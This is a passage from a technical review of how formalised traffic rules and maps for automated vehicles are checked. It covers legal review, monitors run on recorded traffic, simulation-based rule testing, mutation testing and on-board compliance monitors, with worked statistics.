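The studies give this method some support. At the symposium, respondents were wrong in 8 per cent of cases when they compared a formula with a single trace, and in 34 per cent when they wrote a formula. Both tasks involved a formula, so the figures are only weak evidence of how lawyers would do with scenes alone. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers and compliance officers might be better reviewers because they are trained to find edge cases, and that software could generate drives that only just satisfy a specification.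 Siu and colleagues suggest showing example drives next to the rule, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Neither group has tested these ideas.

The lawyer learns little from a drive that clearly breaks the rule, so most scenes should be close to a limit or ones where two versions of the rule give different results. The set also needs drives that the monitor accepts, as in Saha and colleagues' test. The lawyer should answer before seeing the monitor's verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the software found no violation has one more reason to agree.

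## Compare the rules with recorded human driving

The next check is to run a monitor over recordings of real traffic and study the violations it reports. These recordings contain thousands of scenes, including ones that people may not have thought to show the lawyers. If the monitor flags most of the careful drivers in a recording, the formal rule is probably wrong.

The recordings usually come from a drone hovering over the road or from a roadside camera. Software finds each vehicle in the video, follows it from frame to frame and converts its position in the picture to a position on the map, which gives one trace per vehicle. Seen from above, vehicles rarely hide one another, so the monitor can measure the gaps in front of and behind each one. But a trace doesn't include a driver's wave or a police officer's hand signal.

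### What the monitors reported

Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of two places where lanes merge, one in Germany and one in China. The recordings are from INTERACTION, a dataset that concentrates on dense traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a drone dataset of German motorways. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) tests rules for junctions on more than 2,000 road users, some simulated and the rest from drone recordings of two German junctions.

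| Recording | Rule | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| German merge | Merge in turn | About 1% of vehicles |
| German merge | Safe distance to the vehicle in front | About 8% of the time |
| Chinese merge | Merge in turn | More than 2% of vehicles |
| Chinese merge | Safe distance to the vehicle in front | About 4% of the time |
| Both merges | Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | About one lane change in four |
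| German motorways | Safe distance to the vehicle in front | 37.1% of vehicles |
| German motorways | Speed limits | 22.1% of vehicles |
| German motorways | No unnecessary braking | 5.1% of vehicles |
| German motorways | Not faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% of vehicles |
| German motorways | Not impeding the flow of traffic | 0.2% of vehicles |
| German motorways | No stopping, no reversing or U-turns, emergency lane | None |
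| German junctions | Stop at the stop sign | About 10% of vehicles |
| German junctions | Right of way, and giving way when turning left | Almost none |

Esterle and colleagues give no vehicle counts, so the 1 per cent at the German merge could be one driver or fifty. They also applied German rules to the Chinese drivers, so a driver in China who violates a formula has not necessarily broken any law. They mention different regulations as one possible reason for the differences between the two sites.

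Only 36.6 per cent of the motorway vehicles obeyed every rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 1.8 per cent broke more than one. The speeders and the close followers were therefore almost entirely different vehicles. If speeding and following too closely were unrelated, about 8 per cent of vehicles would have done both. Lorries might explain part of this difference. The study limits them to 80 km/h without any tolerance, so a lorry at 85 km/h counts as speeding even if it keeps a safe distance. Sorting the speeders by vehicle type would test this explanation.

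### Percentages of what?

The safe-distance violation rates for the motorways and the German merge measure different things, so the much higher motorway rate doesn't show that drivers there keep a safe distance less often. The motorway rate is the share of vehicles that are too close at least once during the recording, while the merge rate is the share of time spent too close. If 37 per cent of vehicles are each too close for a tenth of their recorded time, the violation rate is 37 per cent by the first measure and 3.7 per cent by the second. The merge has the lower rate even though its rule is stricter, because it assumes a reaction time of one second instead of 0.3.

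A rule's condition may also hold only briefly. Esterle and colleagues treat a lane change as a single instant in their formula, so violations of the safe-lane-change rule take up almost none of the total recording time. When they counted only the instants at which a vehicle was changing lanes, about a quarter were violations.

The 10 per cent violation rate at the stop sign understates how often drivers break the rule, for the same reason. Most vehicles in the junction recordings never pass the sign, but they count as obeying the rule. If, for example, a fifth of the vehicles passed the sign, half of those would have broken the rule.

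The motorway rules with no violations were barely tested, because no vehicle in those recordings stopped, reversed, turned round or had to form an emergency lane. The rules raised no false alarms in flowing traffic, but this does not show whether the monitor would notice a driver who reverses. In work on predicting rule violations, Gressenbuch and Althoff note that critical situations are rare in recorded datasets, so a larger recording may not help much. A study should report how often each rule's condition was true as well as how often drivers broke the rule.

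Newer datasets contain more of these situations. For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) recorded about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours at six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. The dataset includes maps, the state of the lights at each moment, and labels for traffic violations and other risky events. The recordings run continuously from quiet periods to congestion. According to Li and colleagues, datasets such as INTERACTION draw on selected bottleneck periods instead. The rates from the two merges are therefore a poor guide to how people drive on an ordinary day.

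### Five reasons for a reported violation

| Cause | Example at a stop sign |
|---|---|
| The driver broke the law | The car rolls over the line at 10 km/h |
| The formula is wrong | It requires a stop at every line, including those at green lights |
| A threshold is wrong | The car stops 1.5 metres before the line, but the rule only counts stops within one metre |
| The data are noisy | The car is standing still, but its measured position jitters |
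| Context is missing | A police officer waves the driver through |

An error in the map can look like any of these.

Esterle and colleagues write that a violation rate close to 100 per cent would probably indicate an error in the formalisation. None of their published rates is that high, but the recordings helped them find errors in their predicates and correct them step by step.

Esterle and colleagues found many more safe-distance violations than Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had found with an earlier version of the predicate. They attribute the increase to a parameter they added, the reaction time.

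The junction rule for stop signs requires the car to stand still, defined as moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, for three seconds within one metre of the line. The sign's legal description, as the paper gives it, only requires the driver to stop and give way. Maierhofer and colleagues explain the 10 per cent figure by drivers who roll through slowly or stop on the line or just past it. These are probably real violations. But the formula would also flag a driver who stops for two seconds, looks both ways and drives on, and the published figure does not separate the two groups.

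Noise in the recorded positions distorts speed, because software calculates speed from changes in position. At 25 frames per second, a jitter of two centimetres between frames looks like a speed of 0.5 m/s, five times the limit for standing still. Smoothing the trace, as Li and colleagues do, removes most of this jitter. But it can also turn a very short stop into a slow roll, so the monitor would report a violation that never happened.

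Li and colleagues tried to match 13,518 turning movements to the lanes on their maps. Only 6,523, or 48 per cent, ran within six metres of a reference lane. Some of the other drivers may have cut the corner illegally, but a large open junction without lane markings often has no prescribed path. A rule that requires drivers to keep to their lane while turning would flag many of them for leaving a mapped lane that isn't marked on the road.

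The largest review of whether flagged drives are really at fault is *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the quality of driving in general. It scored more than 300,000 clips of human driving with a standard set of rules for comparing driving software, which covers collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Human reviewers then assessed whether the drivers in low-scoring segments had behaved reasonably. They judged only 15.3 per cent of the resulting 33,577 two-second windows to be failures. In one typical false alarm, the rules heavily penalised a driver for moving into the opposite lane to get past a construction zone.

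The 15.3 per cent shows how badly a list of fixed rules can do when none of them covers the situation. It cannot be applied to traffic law, because a jerky but legal stop can also get a low score, and reasonable driving may be illegal. In a separate test, the rule-based score ranked a reasonable drive above a failure only 58 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Sun and colleagues' system, in which a model that processes images and text first selects the rules that matter in the scene, did so 79 per cent of the time.

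### Review flagged and unflagged drives

Somebody has to look at individual drives to tell the five causes apart. For each rule, the engineers draw one random sample from the flagged drives and another from the unflagged ones, and mix them. A reviewer with legal training watches the video of each drive and decides whether the driver broke the rule, again without knowing the monitor's result. The reviewer should be allowed to answer "undecided".

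Estimating how many violations the monitor missed requires checking unflagged drives too, even though nearly all of them will be lawful. Sun and colleagues selected segments with low scores, so their dataset is good for studying false alarms but can't be used to estimate how many bad drives got high scores.

When the reviewer finds a false alarm, an engineer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

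1. Shift the measured positions and speeds by as much as the known measurement error. If the violation disappears, noise may have caused it.
2. Move each threshold within the range that a lawyer would accept. If the violation disappears, the threshold is a likely cause.
3. Search the video for anything the trace leaves out, such as roadworks, a cyclist or an officer.
4. If none of this explains the verdict, examine the formula and its predicates.

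The same steps work for missed violations. Robustness, the margin that some temporal logics compute, also helps. A reading that puts a car 20 centimetres too close may be noise, but one that puts it 15 metres too close almost certainly isn't.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 recorded drives past a stop sign and flags 120. A reviewer looks at 60 of the flagged drives and finds that 30 contain true violations. In a sample of 100 unflagged drives, she finds 2 with violations.

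Half of the flagged sample were true violations, so the monitor found about 60 violations among the 120 drives it flagged. It left 880 drives unflagged and missed violations in about 2 per cent of them, or about 18 drives.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 862 | 880 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged drives that are true violations, is 60/120, or 50 per cent. Recall, the share of true violations that the monitor flagged, is 60/78, or about 77 per cent. The monitor flagged 12 per cent of drives, but the estimated true violation rate is 7.8 per cent.

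The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on just two drives. With random sampling, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of missed violations runs from 3 to 59. Even if the count of 60 found violations were exact, recall could be anywhere between 50 and 95 per cent. If the reviewer looked at 400 unflagged drives and found 8 violations, the estimate of missed violations would still be 18, but the interval would shrink to between about 10 and 30. Recall would then lie between 67 and 86 per cent. The reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on the unflagged drives.

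The false alarms show what to repair. Suppose the 30 in the sample have these causes:

| What happened | Drives | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped one to three metres before the line | 16 | Count stops within three metres |
| The car stopped at the line for less than three seconds | 8 | Require a shorter stop |
| The car stood still but seemed to creep | 4 | Smooth the trace better |
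| An officer waved the driver through | 2 | Record officers, or leave these drives out |

If a lawyer accepts the first two repairs, about 48 of the 120 flags disappear. The monitor then flags 72 drives, 60 of which are true violations, so precision rises to 83 per cent.

The new distance must not be too long. If the engineers chose eight metres instead of three, the monitor would count a driver waiting second in the queue as having stopped at the line. He could then follow the first car across without stopping again, and the monitor would not report the violation.

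Both missed violations happened in a turning lane that the map does not link to the stop sign, so the rule never applied there. Correcting that one map entry may recover most of the 18. The engineers should then repeat the review on new recordings, because they fitted the repaired rule to drives they had already seen.

### Common driving is not lawful driving

The obvious objection to this method is that traffic law does not depend on what most drivers do. If 70 per cent of drivers roll through a stop sign, a monitor that flags all of them may be working correctly. An engineer who loosens the rule until few drivers break it only stops the monitor from flagging common violations.

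The objection is right that violation rates never settle whether a rule is correct, so the review relies on a lawyer's judgment of individual drives instead of an acceptable rate. A surprising rate is still a good reason to check the rule. Traffic rules are meant for ordinary people, so an interpretation of the law that a careful driver could not follow is probably wrong.

Read literally, Bozga and Sifakis's all-way-stop formula forbids two cars to wait at the same time. Any recording of a busy junction would show cars breaking this rule within minutes, but no lawyer would call that a violation. We can see that the rule is absurd without assuming that the recorded drivers obeyed the law.

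Recorded driving is much less useful for finding rules that are too lax. A monitor for the vacuous version of the right-hand rule would report no violations in any recording, the same result as if every driver had obeyed the rule. To find this fault, a reviewer would have to notice an unflagged drive in which a driver takes someone else's turn.

### Rules learned from traffic

Engineers can also skip the statute and let software derive rules from the recordings. Mehdipour and colleagues describe work that uses machine learning to infer formal rules from data and to estimate how important different rules are relative to one another. The simplest version starts from a formula with a blank for the number:

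G( follows(i, j) → gap(i, j) > c · v(i) )

The formula requires a car following another to always leave a gap of at least c seconds. The software sets c so that, say, 95 per cent of the recorded drivers satisfy the formula. If 5 per cent of them come within 0.6 seconds of the car in front, c is 0.6, and the "sufficient distance" at 108 km/h is 18 metres.

This rule is defined so that 5 per cent of the drivers break it, however well or badly they all drive. If drivers start following other cars more closely next year, the rule will allow shorter gaps. The method finds unusual drivers, and whether they are also breaking the law depends on how the others drive.

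Values learned from driving data also vary from place to place under the same law. Li and colleagues measured the time gaps that drivers accepted when turning across traffic. The median was 3.6 seconds at the junction in Changchun and 7.55 seconds at one in Chongqing. They suggest that layout, visibility and room to manoeuvre partly explain the difference. The Chongqing sample was small, but software that learned a "safe gap" in Changchun would accept turns that most of the drivers recorded in Chongqing would not have made.

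Human judgements can also carry habits into a rule. Sun and colleagues set each rule's threshold to agree as closely as possible with their reviewers. When the reviewers considered a drive reasonable but a rule scored it below the threshold, the rule was labelled in the training data as not applying in that situation. This makes sense for judging driving quality, but for traffic law it would turn every widely tolerated offence into an exception. If reviewers saw nothing wrong with driving at 55 km/h on an empty street with a limit of 50, the software would learn that the limit does not apply on empty streets.

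A car that learns by imitation can learn to break traffic rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a model trained on expert demonstrations against rules from the UK Highway Code. On icy roads, the model complied with the rule on safe speed only 43.6 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. Further training that rewarded compliance raised the figure to 100 per cent. But because the reward came from the formal rules, a model trained this way would also learn any mistakes in them.

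Learning from violations is appropriate for predicting what other people will do. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a system that uses formal rules, and their estimated importance, to predict the movements of nearby vehicles. Some drivers don't stop at stop signs, so a car's prediction software should account for how often this happens. Problems arise when someone copies these learned patterns into the rules for the car's own driving.

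Traffic data can also help where the law refers to other traffic. The German code forbids impeding the flow of traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. Esterle and colleagues mention earlier work that defines this as falling too far below the average speed of the surrounding vehicles. Recordings are the right source for that average, but a lawyer still has to decide how far below it a driver may go.

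## Use simulation to expose wrong rules and wrong maps

In a simulator, engineers can stage scenes that are rare in recordings of real traffic, such as near misses or drivers who go out of turn, and repeat them as often as they like.

To test the rules and the map in simulation, an engineer scripts a driver who, for example, pulls out in front of a car with priority, and writes down beforehand whether the law allows it. If the monitor's result differs, the fault is in the rules, the map or the simulator. In most published work, researchers instead use simulation to test the vehicle. They assume the rules and the map are correct and attribute any reported violation to the vehicle.

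### Simulator, scenario engine and monitor

Bozga and Sifakis, who developed the metric-graph maps, propose a test environment made of three programs. The simulator computes every vehicle's new position and speed after each short time step. The scenario engine gives vehicles instructions, such as "accelerate towards the junction", to create unusual or dangerous scenes. The monitor checks each run against the rules as it happens and returns the results to the scenario engine, which uses them to choose the next scenes.

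The number of possible scenes is infinite, so the engine needs a way to choose which ones to test. Bozga and Sifakis suggest looking at how many rules are active at once, meaning their conditions apply. A lone car at an all-way stop activates few rules. A second car that stops at the same time activates the right-hand rule, and an oncoming car that wants to turn activates another. The engine would start with single junctions and merges, add active rules, and then place the difficult scenes in a larger map. To run fewer tests, it could group scenes that the monitor cannot distinguish and run one from each group.

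This is a sensible way to test a vehicle in difficult situations, but it can miss wrong rules because it uses the formal rules and the map to count active rules. If the map lacks one arm of a crossroads, the rules for four-way junctions are inactive there, so the engine ranks the place as low-risk and tests elsewhere. Grouping has a similar problem. If a formula omits an exception for police officers, the monitor cannot distinguish a scene with an officer from one without, and the engine may never run the scene with the officer.

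### Four autopilots at the limit

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built an environment of this kind. They tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones that come with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. Each test places the car just far enough from a junction or merging point to be able to stop. The researchers then vary the distances to other cars around the values at which going ahead becomes safe. For a crossing with a yield sign, that condition is

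v_l · AT(v_e, x_e + cd) ≤ x_a

Here v_l is the speed limit on the main road. AT is the time the tested car takes, accelerating from speed v_e, to travel the distance x_e to the junction and then cross the junction, which has length cd. A car approaching on the main road must be at least x_a away, so that it cannot arrive before the tested car has left the junction.

| Situation | Tests | Defects | Share |
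|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| Traffic light turning yellow | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

The defects include collisions, software failures and broken rules. We can infer little about ordinary driving from the percentages, because the tests cluster around the point where an autopilot has to switch from waiting to going.

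Li and colleagues wrote the rules for junctions themselves. One rule forbids two vehicles from being in the "critical zone" at the same time, and this zone covers 24 metres of the tested car's route. Of the 1,819 defects at yield-sign crossings, 879 are violations of this rule alone, with no collision. But a yield sign requires drivers to give way, which may not mean that only one car can be on those 24 metres of road at a time. If a lawyer found the rule stricter than the law, the share of defective runs would fall from 50 to 26 per cent without any change in how the autopilots drove.

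The program that checks the runs also has a rule that assigns fault to the car whose front hits the other. In 593 of the 781 merging collisions, the car on the main road ran into the merging car, so the program would assign fault to the driver with priority. A court would probably ask first why the merging driver pulled out. The totals in the table include both kinds of collision, so they do not depend on this rule, but a developer who reused the rule to assign responsibility would get doubtful results.

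A clean result can be just as hard to interpret. Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. The rules in these tests specify when a car must not go, so a car that never goes satisfies all of them.

The study cannot reveal a mismatch between a map and a street. The four autopilots read different map formats, and no existing map was available in every format, so the researchers drew their own.

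### Highway Code rules, alone and together

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns rules from the UK Highway Code into database queries, which it calls assertions. The database stores the shapes of lanes and vehicles and can check a simulated or real drive step by step. Most assertions refer to a particular moment, such as when a car starts to enter the next lane.

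| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Throughout the drive | The car stays below the speed limit |
| Execution condition | At the chosen moment | The road ahead is clear for long enough when the car begins to overtake |
| Pre-condition | Before it | The car has indicated for five seconds when it enters an exit lane |
| Post-condition | After it | A car that indicates for an exit takes it within a set time |

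The two indicator rules catch opposite faults. If the engineers checked only the pre-condition, a scripted driver who left the indicator on for the whole trip would pass the check at every exit, which would show them that a rule is missing.

Several rules can share one query. For example, the database can represent the thinking and braking distances in Rule 126 as areas of road in front of the car, which any rule can then use. This saves work, but if the braking distance is wrong, every rule that uses it will be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between those rules doesn't show that the distance is right.

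*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining these checks with proofs. It is a vision paper and reports no experiment. A proof usually covers one property and rests on assumptions, so the paper suggests running simulations at the edges of those assumptions and where separately proved rules might require different actions. Bozga and Sifakis's collision theorem, for instance, assumes that a car's field of view never shrinks as it moves forward. A good test would have the car edge forward until a parked lorry suddenly hides the side road.

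Marsso and colleagues derive test scenarios from a formal model. The engineer states the desired outcome, called a "test purpose". One program finds moves that lead to it, and another converts them into a scenario for a driving simulator. An engineer could ask for a legally awkward scene, such as four cars stopping together, if the model contains the necessary traffic rules.

### Tests derived from the law

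In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) generated tests from the formal rules. They examined 60 provisions of Chinese traffic law that constrain an automated vehicle. They could express 57 in their specification language but test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary features, such as railway tracks. They could not test any of the 12 motorway provisions.

The software first lists the different ways to break a rule. Take the rule "at a red light or a stop sign, the car stops", with r for the light, s for the sign and h for stopping:

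G( (r ∨ s) → h )

There are two ways to break it:

F(r ∧ ¬h) and F(s ∧ ¬h)

A driver can break a traffic rule in different ways, such as failing to stop at a light or at a sign. For each way, the testing software measures how close a simulated drive came to breaking the rule. It keeps the closest scenes and changes details such as positions, speeds and weather to generate new tests. Two versions of the Apollo driving system violated 14 provisions, and 173 of the generated tests also caused accidents.

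Some of these violations may come from errors in the formulas. Article 38 says that vehicles are "allowed to pass" at a green light. The formula requires a car with a free path to be moving within two time steps, so staying put at a green light counts as a violation. This repeats the mistake in the all-way-stop formula, which also turned a permission into a requirement.

The formula for yellow lights requires a car to stop if the light is yellow and the stop line is at most 3.5 units ahead, presumably metres. Sun and colleagues describe this as a safe stopping distance, but according to Li and colleagues, a later version of Apollo needs 6.1 metres to stop from 18 km/h and 17.3 metres from 36 km/h. If the light turns yellow when a car travelling at either speed is 3.5 metres from the line, the car can drive on and violate the formula, or brake and stop beyond the line. Stopping beyond the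 line satisfies the formula because it checks only speed.

Engineers could find thresholds like this one systematically by simulating an ideal driver with realistic brakes and looking for situations in which even that driver cannot do what the rule intends. If they find one, they need to examine the rule before blaming a vehicle.

Newer generators trigger more types of violation in less time. *ROMAN* (2026) reports violations of all 81 clauses in its formal version of Chinese traffic law. At junctions of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed eight of these clauses. ROMAN also uses a language model to rate the risk of each violation, and concentrates on the dangerous ones. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a language model to convert the laws into constraints on scenes. Its system triggered all ten types of violation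 in the experiment, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. The best earlier tool triggered nine and took 9.0 minutes.

ROMAN has shown that none of the 81 clauses is vacuous, because a drive cannot break a vacuous formula. The results do not show that the drives were illegal, since a formula may forbid more than the law does. Overly strict formulas are also easier to break, so they raise a generator's score.

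### A mistake that every program shares

Suppose a side road has a give-way sign where it meets a main road, but the map wrongly shows the side road as having priority. The simulator, the scenario engine, the monitor and the tested car all use this map. In one test, the tested car waits on the side road while another car, 30 metres away, approaches on the main road at 50 km/h.

| Program | What it takes from the map | What happens |
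|---|---|---|
| Tested car | It has priority | It pulls out |
| Simulator | Traffic on the main road gives way | The other car brakes |
| Monitor | The tested car had priority | It reports no violation |
| Scenario engine | Nothing went wrong here | It moves on to other junctions |

The engineers could run this test a million times without seeing a collision or a violation, even though on the real street the other driver is 2.2 seconds away and expects the car to wait.

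A wrong reading of the law can go undetected in the same way. If everyone on the project wrongly believes that the larger road has priority at a certain kind of junction, the simulated drivers will follow that rule and the monitor will report no violation.

Published systems share information like this for good reasons. LawBreaker's monitor uses exactly the same data as the vehicle, so that a delay in the simulator is not mistaken for a fault in the vehicle. In Marsso and colleagues' model of a car's perception, one component keeps the map, sends it to the obstacles and the simulated laser scanner, and reports collisions. If the map puts a building in the wrong place, the obstacles, the scanner and the collision check all use the wrong position.

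In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured how such sharing affects tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checks the width of a holding pattern, the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits. A deliberate error in the code reduced the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24 per cent narrower. The test allows a deviation of only 6 per cent, but it passed because it used the same faulty code to calculate the expected width. When Canedo based the test on published flight procedures instead, it caught 8 more of 46 deliberate errors. Making a sound test share code in the same way caused it to miss 4 of 19 errors.

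The figures come from one system and one author, so the proportions may differ for traffic rules. The mechanism is the same, though. The measured and expected values change together, so the comparison never fails. A vacuity test does not detect this because the comparison can fail in principle.

### Bring in something from outside

At least one part of the test has to come from a different source. For the side road, another team could draw a second map from the regulation orders or from a visit. If each team gets the priority wrong at 50 of 1,000 junctions, and their mistakes are independent, only two or three junctions will be wrong in both maps. Comparing the maps would reveal nearly all the other mistakes, but it would miss any that both teams copied from the same register.

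**Independent formalisations.** Two teams can also write the same provision as a formula and run both monitors on the same simulated traces. Even a shared formula can produce different verdicts in different tools. LawBreaker's formula for junctions without traffic lights requires the car to be almost stationary "until" no vehicle with priority is ahead. Suppose a driver rolls through an empty junction at 20 km/h. Under the definition of "until" that Sun and colleagues print, the driver has broken the rule, because the car must still be almost stationary at the moment the way is free. Under the definition in Zeng and colleagues' work on dangerous test scenarios, the driver has complied, because the car only has to be almost stationary before that moment and the way was free from the start. The Chinese provision tells drivers to stop and look at junctions without signs or markings. A lawyer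 could settle the disagreement quickly, but running only one of the monitors would not have revealed it.

**Deliberate errors.** Software engineers measure the quality of their tests by planting errors, a method called mutation testing. A simple case is to swap "right of" for "left of" in a formula and see whether any verdict changes. In a driving model, they could also reverse a priority, detach a sign from its lane, change a speed limit from 30 to 50 or replace "and" with "or".

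Engineers should do this twice with the map, first corrupting only the monitor's copy and then the copy that all the programs share. Suppose the tests find 34 of 40 errors the first time but only 11 the second. Sharing the map then hides 23 errors that the tests could otherwise find. The engineers should also look at the six errors that the tests missed both times. Some may be harmless, such as a reversed priority between two lanes whose paths never cross, and the rest show which scenes are missing from the tests.

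*Mind the map!* (2023) describes a tool that automatically corrupts correct maps. It deletes or adds elements, shifts pedestrian crossings, and moves, rotates or warps the map. The tool is meant for software that estimates maps from sensor data, so it changes lane lines, road edges and crossings. A version for traffic rules would also need to change priorities, signs and speed limits.

People who have not seen the formulas can judge simulated drives, just as they can judge recorded ones. But if the simulator's map is wrong, the animation may show the give-way sign on the wrong road, and a reviewer watching it will agree with the monitor's mistaken verdict. The reviewer therefore needs photographs of the real junction.

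Crash reports could supply verdicts from people outside the project. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns crash summaries and sketches into simulated scenes for testing Autoware. Its rules come from the California driver's handbook, and the researchers compared them with the state's Vehicle Code. Where a police officer recorded which driver failed to yield, one could replay the crash and check whether the monitor identifies the same driver. Officers make mistakes too, but those mistakes don't come from errors in the developer's map.

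*Ego2Flow* (2026) applies an outside check to maps made from recordings of real roads. One program builds the simulated map, and separate reviewers accept or reject it. They first compare the map with the source material, including the traffic controls. Then they send simulated cars along its routes and replay the recorded road users at their original times. Such a replay could expose the error at the side road if a monitor ran at the same time. The recorded drivers on the main road would go straight through, and the monitor would flag nearly all of them for failing to give way, which would prompt someone to check the sign.

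### When has a rule been tested?

In software testing, coverage can mean the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Bozga and Sifakis note that the equivalent for automated driving is unclear. For a single rule, however, one can list the scenes that a reasonable test should include. The table lists them for the right-hand rule at an all-way stop, with a half-second tolerance and an exception for four simultaneous arrivals.

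| What to test | Scene |
|---|---|
| The condition arises | Two cars stop together at neighbouring entrances |
| The monitor accepts a lawful drive | The car on the right goes first |
| The monitor reports an unlawful drive | The other car goes first |
| Both sides of the threshold | The cars stop 0.4 seconds apart, then 0.6 |
| The exception | Four cars stop together, then only three |
| Another layout | The roads meet at 55 degrees instead of 90 |

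A more mechanical measure is to list the ways to break each rule and count how many the tests find. LawBreaker lists 82 ways to break the 24 testable provisions. In runs of 420 tests, LawBreaker found between 16 and 25 of them on average, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo, while random tests found between 15 and 24.

Such low figures do not necessarily mean the tests were poor. A junction scenario gives a vehicle few chances to overtake badly, and the vehicle may have obeyed the rule. A perfect driver would never break a rule, so the measure would be zero however thorough the tests were. To test the rules, engineers should therefore replace the autopilot with scripted drivers that break each rule in every way on the list. Any violation the monitor misses reveals a fault in the model.

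If no violations of a rule occur in simulation, the rule may never have applied, as with recorded traffic. Sun and colleagues report no violations of the provision on junctions without traffic lights, but the two junction scenarios they describe for their coverage experiment both have lights.

Testing one scene from each group, as Bozga and Sifakis suggest, also works only if the vehicle behaves the same way throughout the group. Apollo did not do so in one set of merging tests, where it started from a standstill with a car on the main road 90 metres away. When the next car ahead was 5 to 30 metres beyond the merging point, Apollo merged safely. At 35 to 85 metres it waited, and at 90 metres or more, where it had the most room, it hit the car on the main road. Formal rules are easier to cover than autopilots because their thresholds are written down, so a tester knows which values to test.

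The distance driven does not measure any of this. A simulated car can cover ten million kilometres of motorway without meeting an all-way stop. If a conflict between two rules arises once in a million kilometres of mixed driving, a simulated car would have to drive about three million kilometres for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, and a single encounter would test only one side of one threshold. A scripted scene can test both sides of the threshold in a couple of minutes.

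## Learn from vehicles on public roads

Cars on public roads meet situations that the authors of scripted scenes didn't think of, and the cars' logs record how they responded. A monitor can check these logs against traffic rules, either on board during the drive or offline afterwards.

### In the car or in the office

An on-board monitor can give a warning in time, but it has only the car's own data. If the cameras miss a pedestrian at a crossing, the monitor reports no violation. In the office, somebody can watch the video, add the pedestrian to the trace and run the same formula again. They can also use a corrected map or the regulation order.

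*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early on-board monitor for Chinese traffic law. Each rule has a trigger and a judgment. For example, if the vehicle is on the main carriageway of a motorway, below 100 km/h, with another vehicle ahead in its lane (the trigger), the gap must exceed 50 metres (the judgment). The monitor evaluates only the rules whose triggers are active, which takes about 1.3 milliseconds each time. It receives the map and the positions of other vehicles from the driving system it is checking, so it shares that system's errors.

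Yu and colleagues took thresholds for vague rules from recorded human driving. Chinese law forbids driving on the line between lanes, but a car has to cross the line to change lanes. In 99 per cent of recorded lane changes, the vehicle was on the line for no more than six seconds, so the monitor allows six seconds. A lorry travelling at 90 km/h could straddle the line for 150 metres without the monitor reporting a violation. Yu and colleagues argue that drivers will not accept penalties based on thresholds most people exceed. That is a reason for police to be lenient, but it doesn't establish what the law requires. The researchers also want government agencies and others to help decide the final values.

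Another rule forbids impeding other vehicles when changing lanes. Yu and colleagues checked whether the driver behind braked noticeably or swerved, and whether the gap was safe, then fitted a minimum distance to these data. This distance wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed 8 that broke the rule. They write that a monitor for law enforcement should have few false alarms, yet they accepted a false-positive rate of 24 per cent.

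On recordings of congested Chinese motorways, the monitor flagged 95 per cent of the vehicles it checked for breaking the speed rule and 84 per cent for breaking the distance rule. Yu and colleagues attribute this to slow traffic, which made it hard to keep to the minimum speed and the minimum gap. Esterle and colleagues treat a rate close to 100 per cent as a sign of an error in the formula. This looks like such an error, because a driver in a queue cannot reach 100 km/h. Without an exception for congestion, a fleet's monitor would produce thousands of these reports every rush hour, and engineers would struggle to find the real violations among them.

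In a road test at a site in Shandong, an automated lorry followed too closely, cut in front of another vehicle and drove along a lane line. The monitor reported all three violations, the last one six seconds after the lorry touched the line. The monitor can therefore apply its thresholds to live data, but three staged violations are not enough to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm on a long drive.

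### Twenty driving systems in one test

Jian and colleagues, whose method derives driving requirements from Chinese law, tested a monitor on many more systems. At a national competition, 20 automated driving systems from research institutions drove through 15 scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. A computer in the boot of each car received data on how the car and the virtual road users moved, and compared it with the legal requirements for that scenario.

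| Kind of violation | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal manoeuvre across lane markings | 85% (17 of 20) | Crossing a double solid yellow line, changing lanes across a solid white line, straddling a dashed line for a long time |
| Failure to yield | More than half | Not giving way to an emergency vehicle, to oncoming traffic at a junction without lights, or to a pedestrian at a marked crossing |

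Each percentage is the share of systems that committed a violation at least once, so a system that crossed a line once counts as much as one that did so in every scenario. Jian and colleagues also designed the scenarios to provoke violations, using situations in which human drivers often break the law. The figures are weak evidence of how these systems would behave on an ordinary trip, and no evidence about commercial robotaxis, which were not tested.

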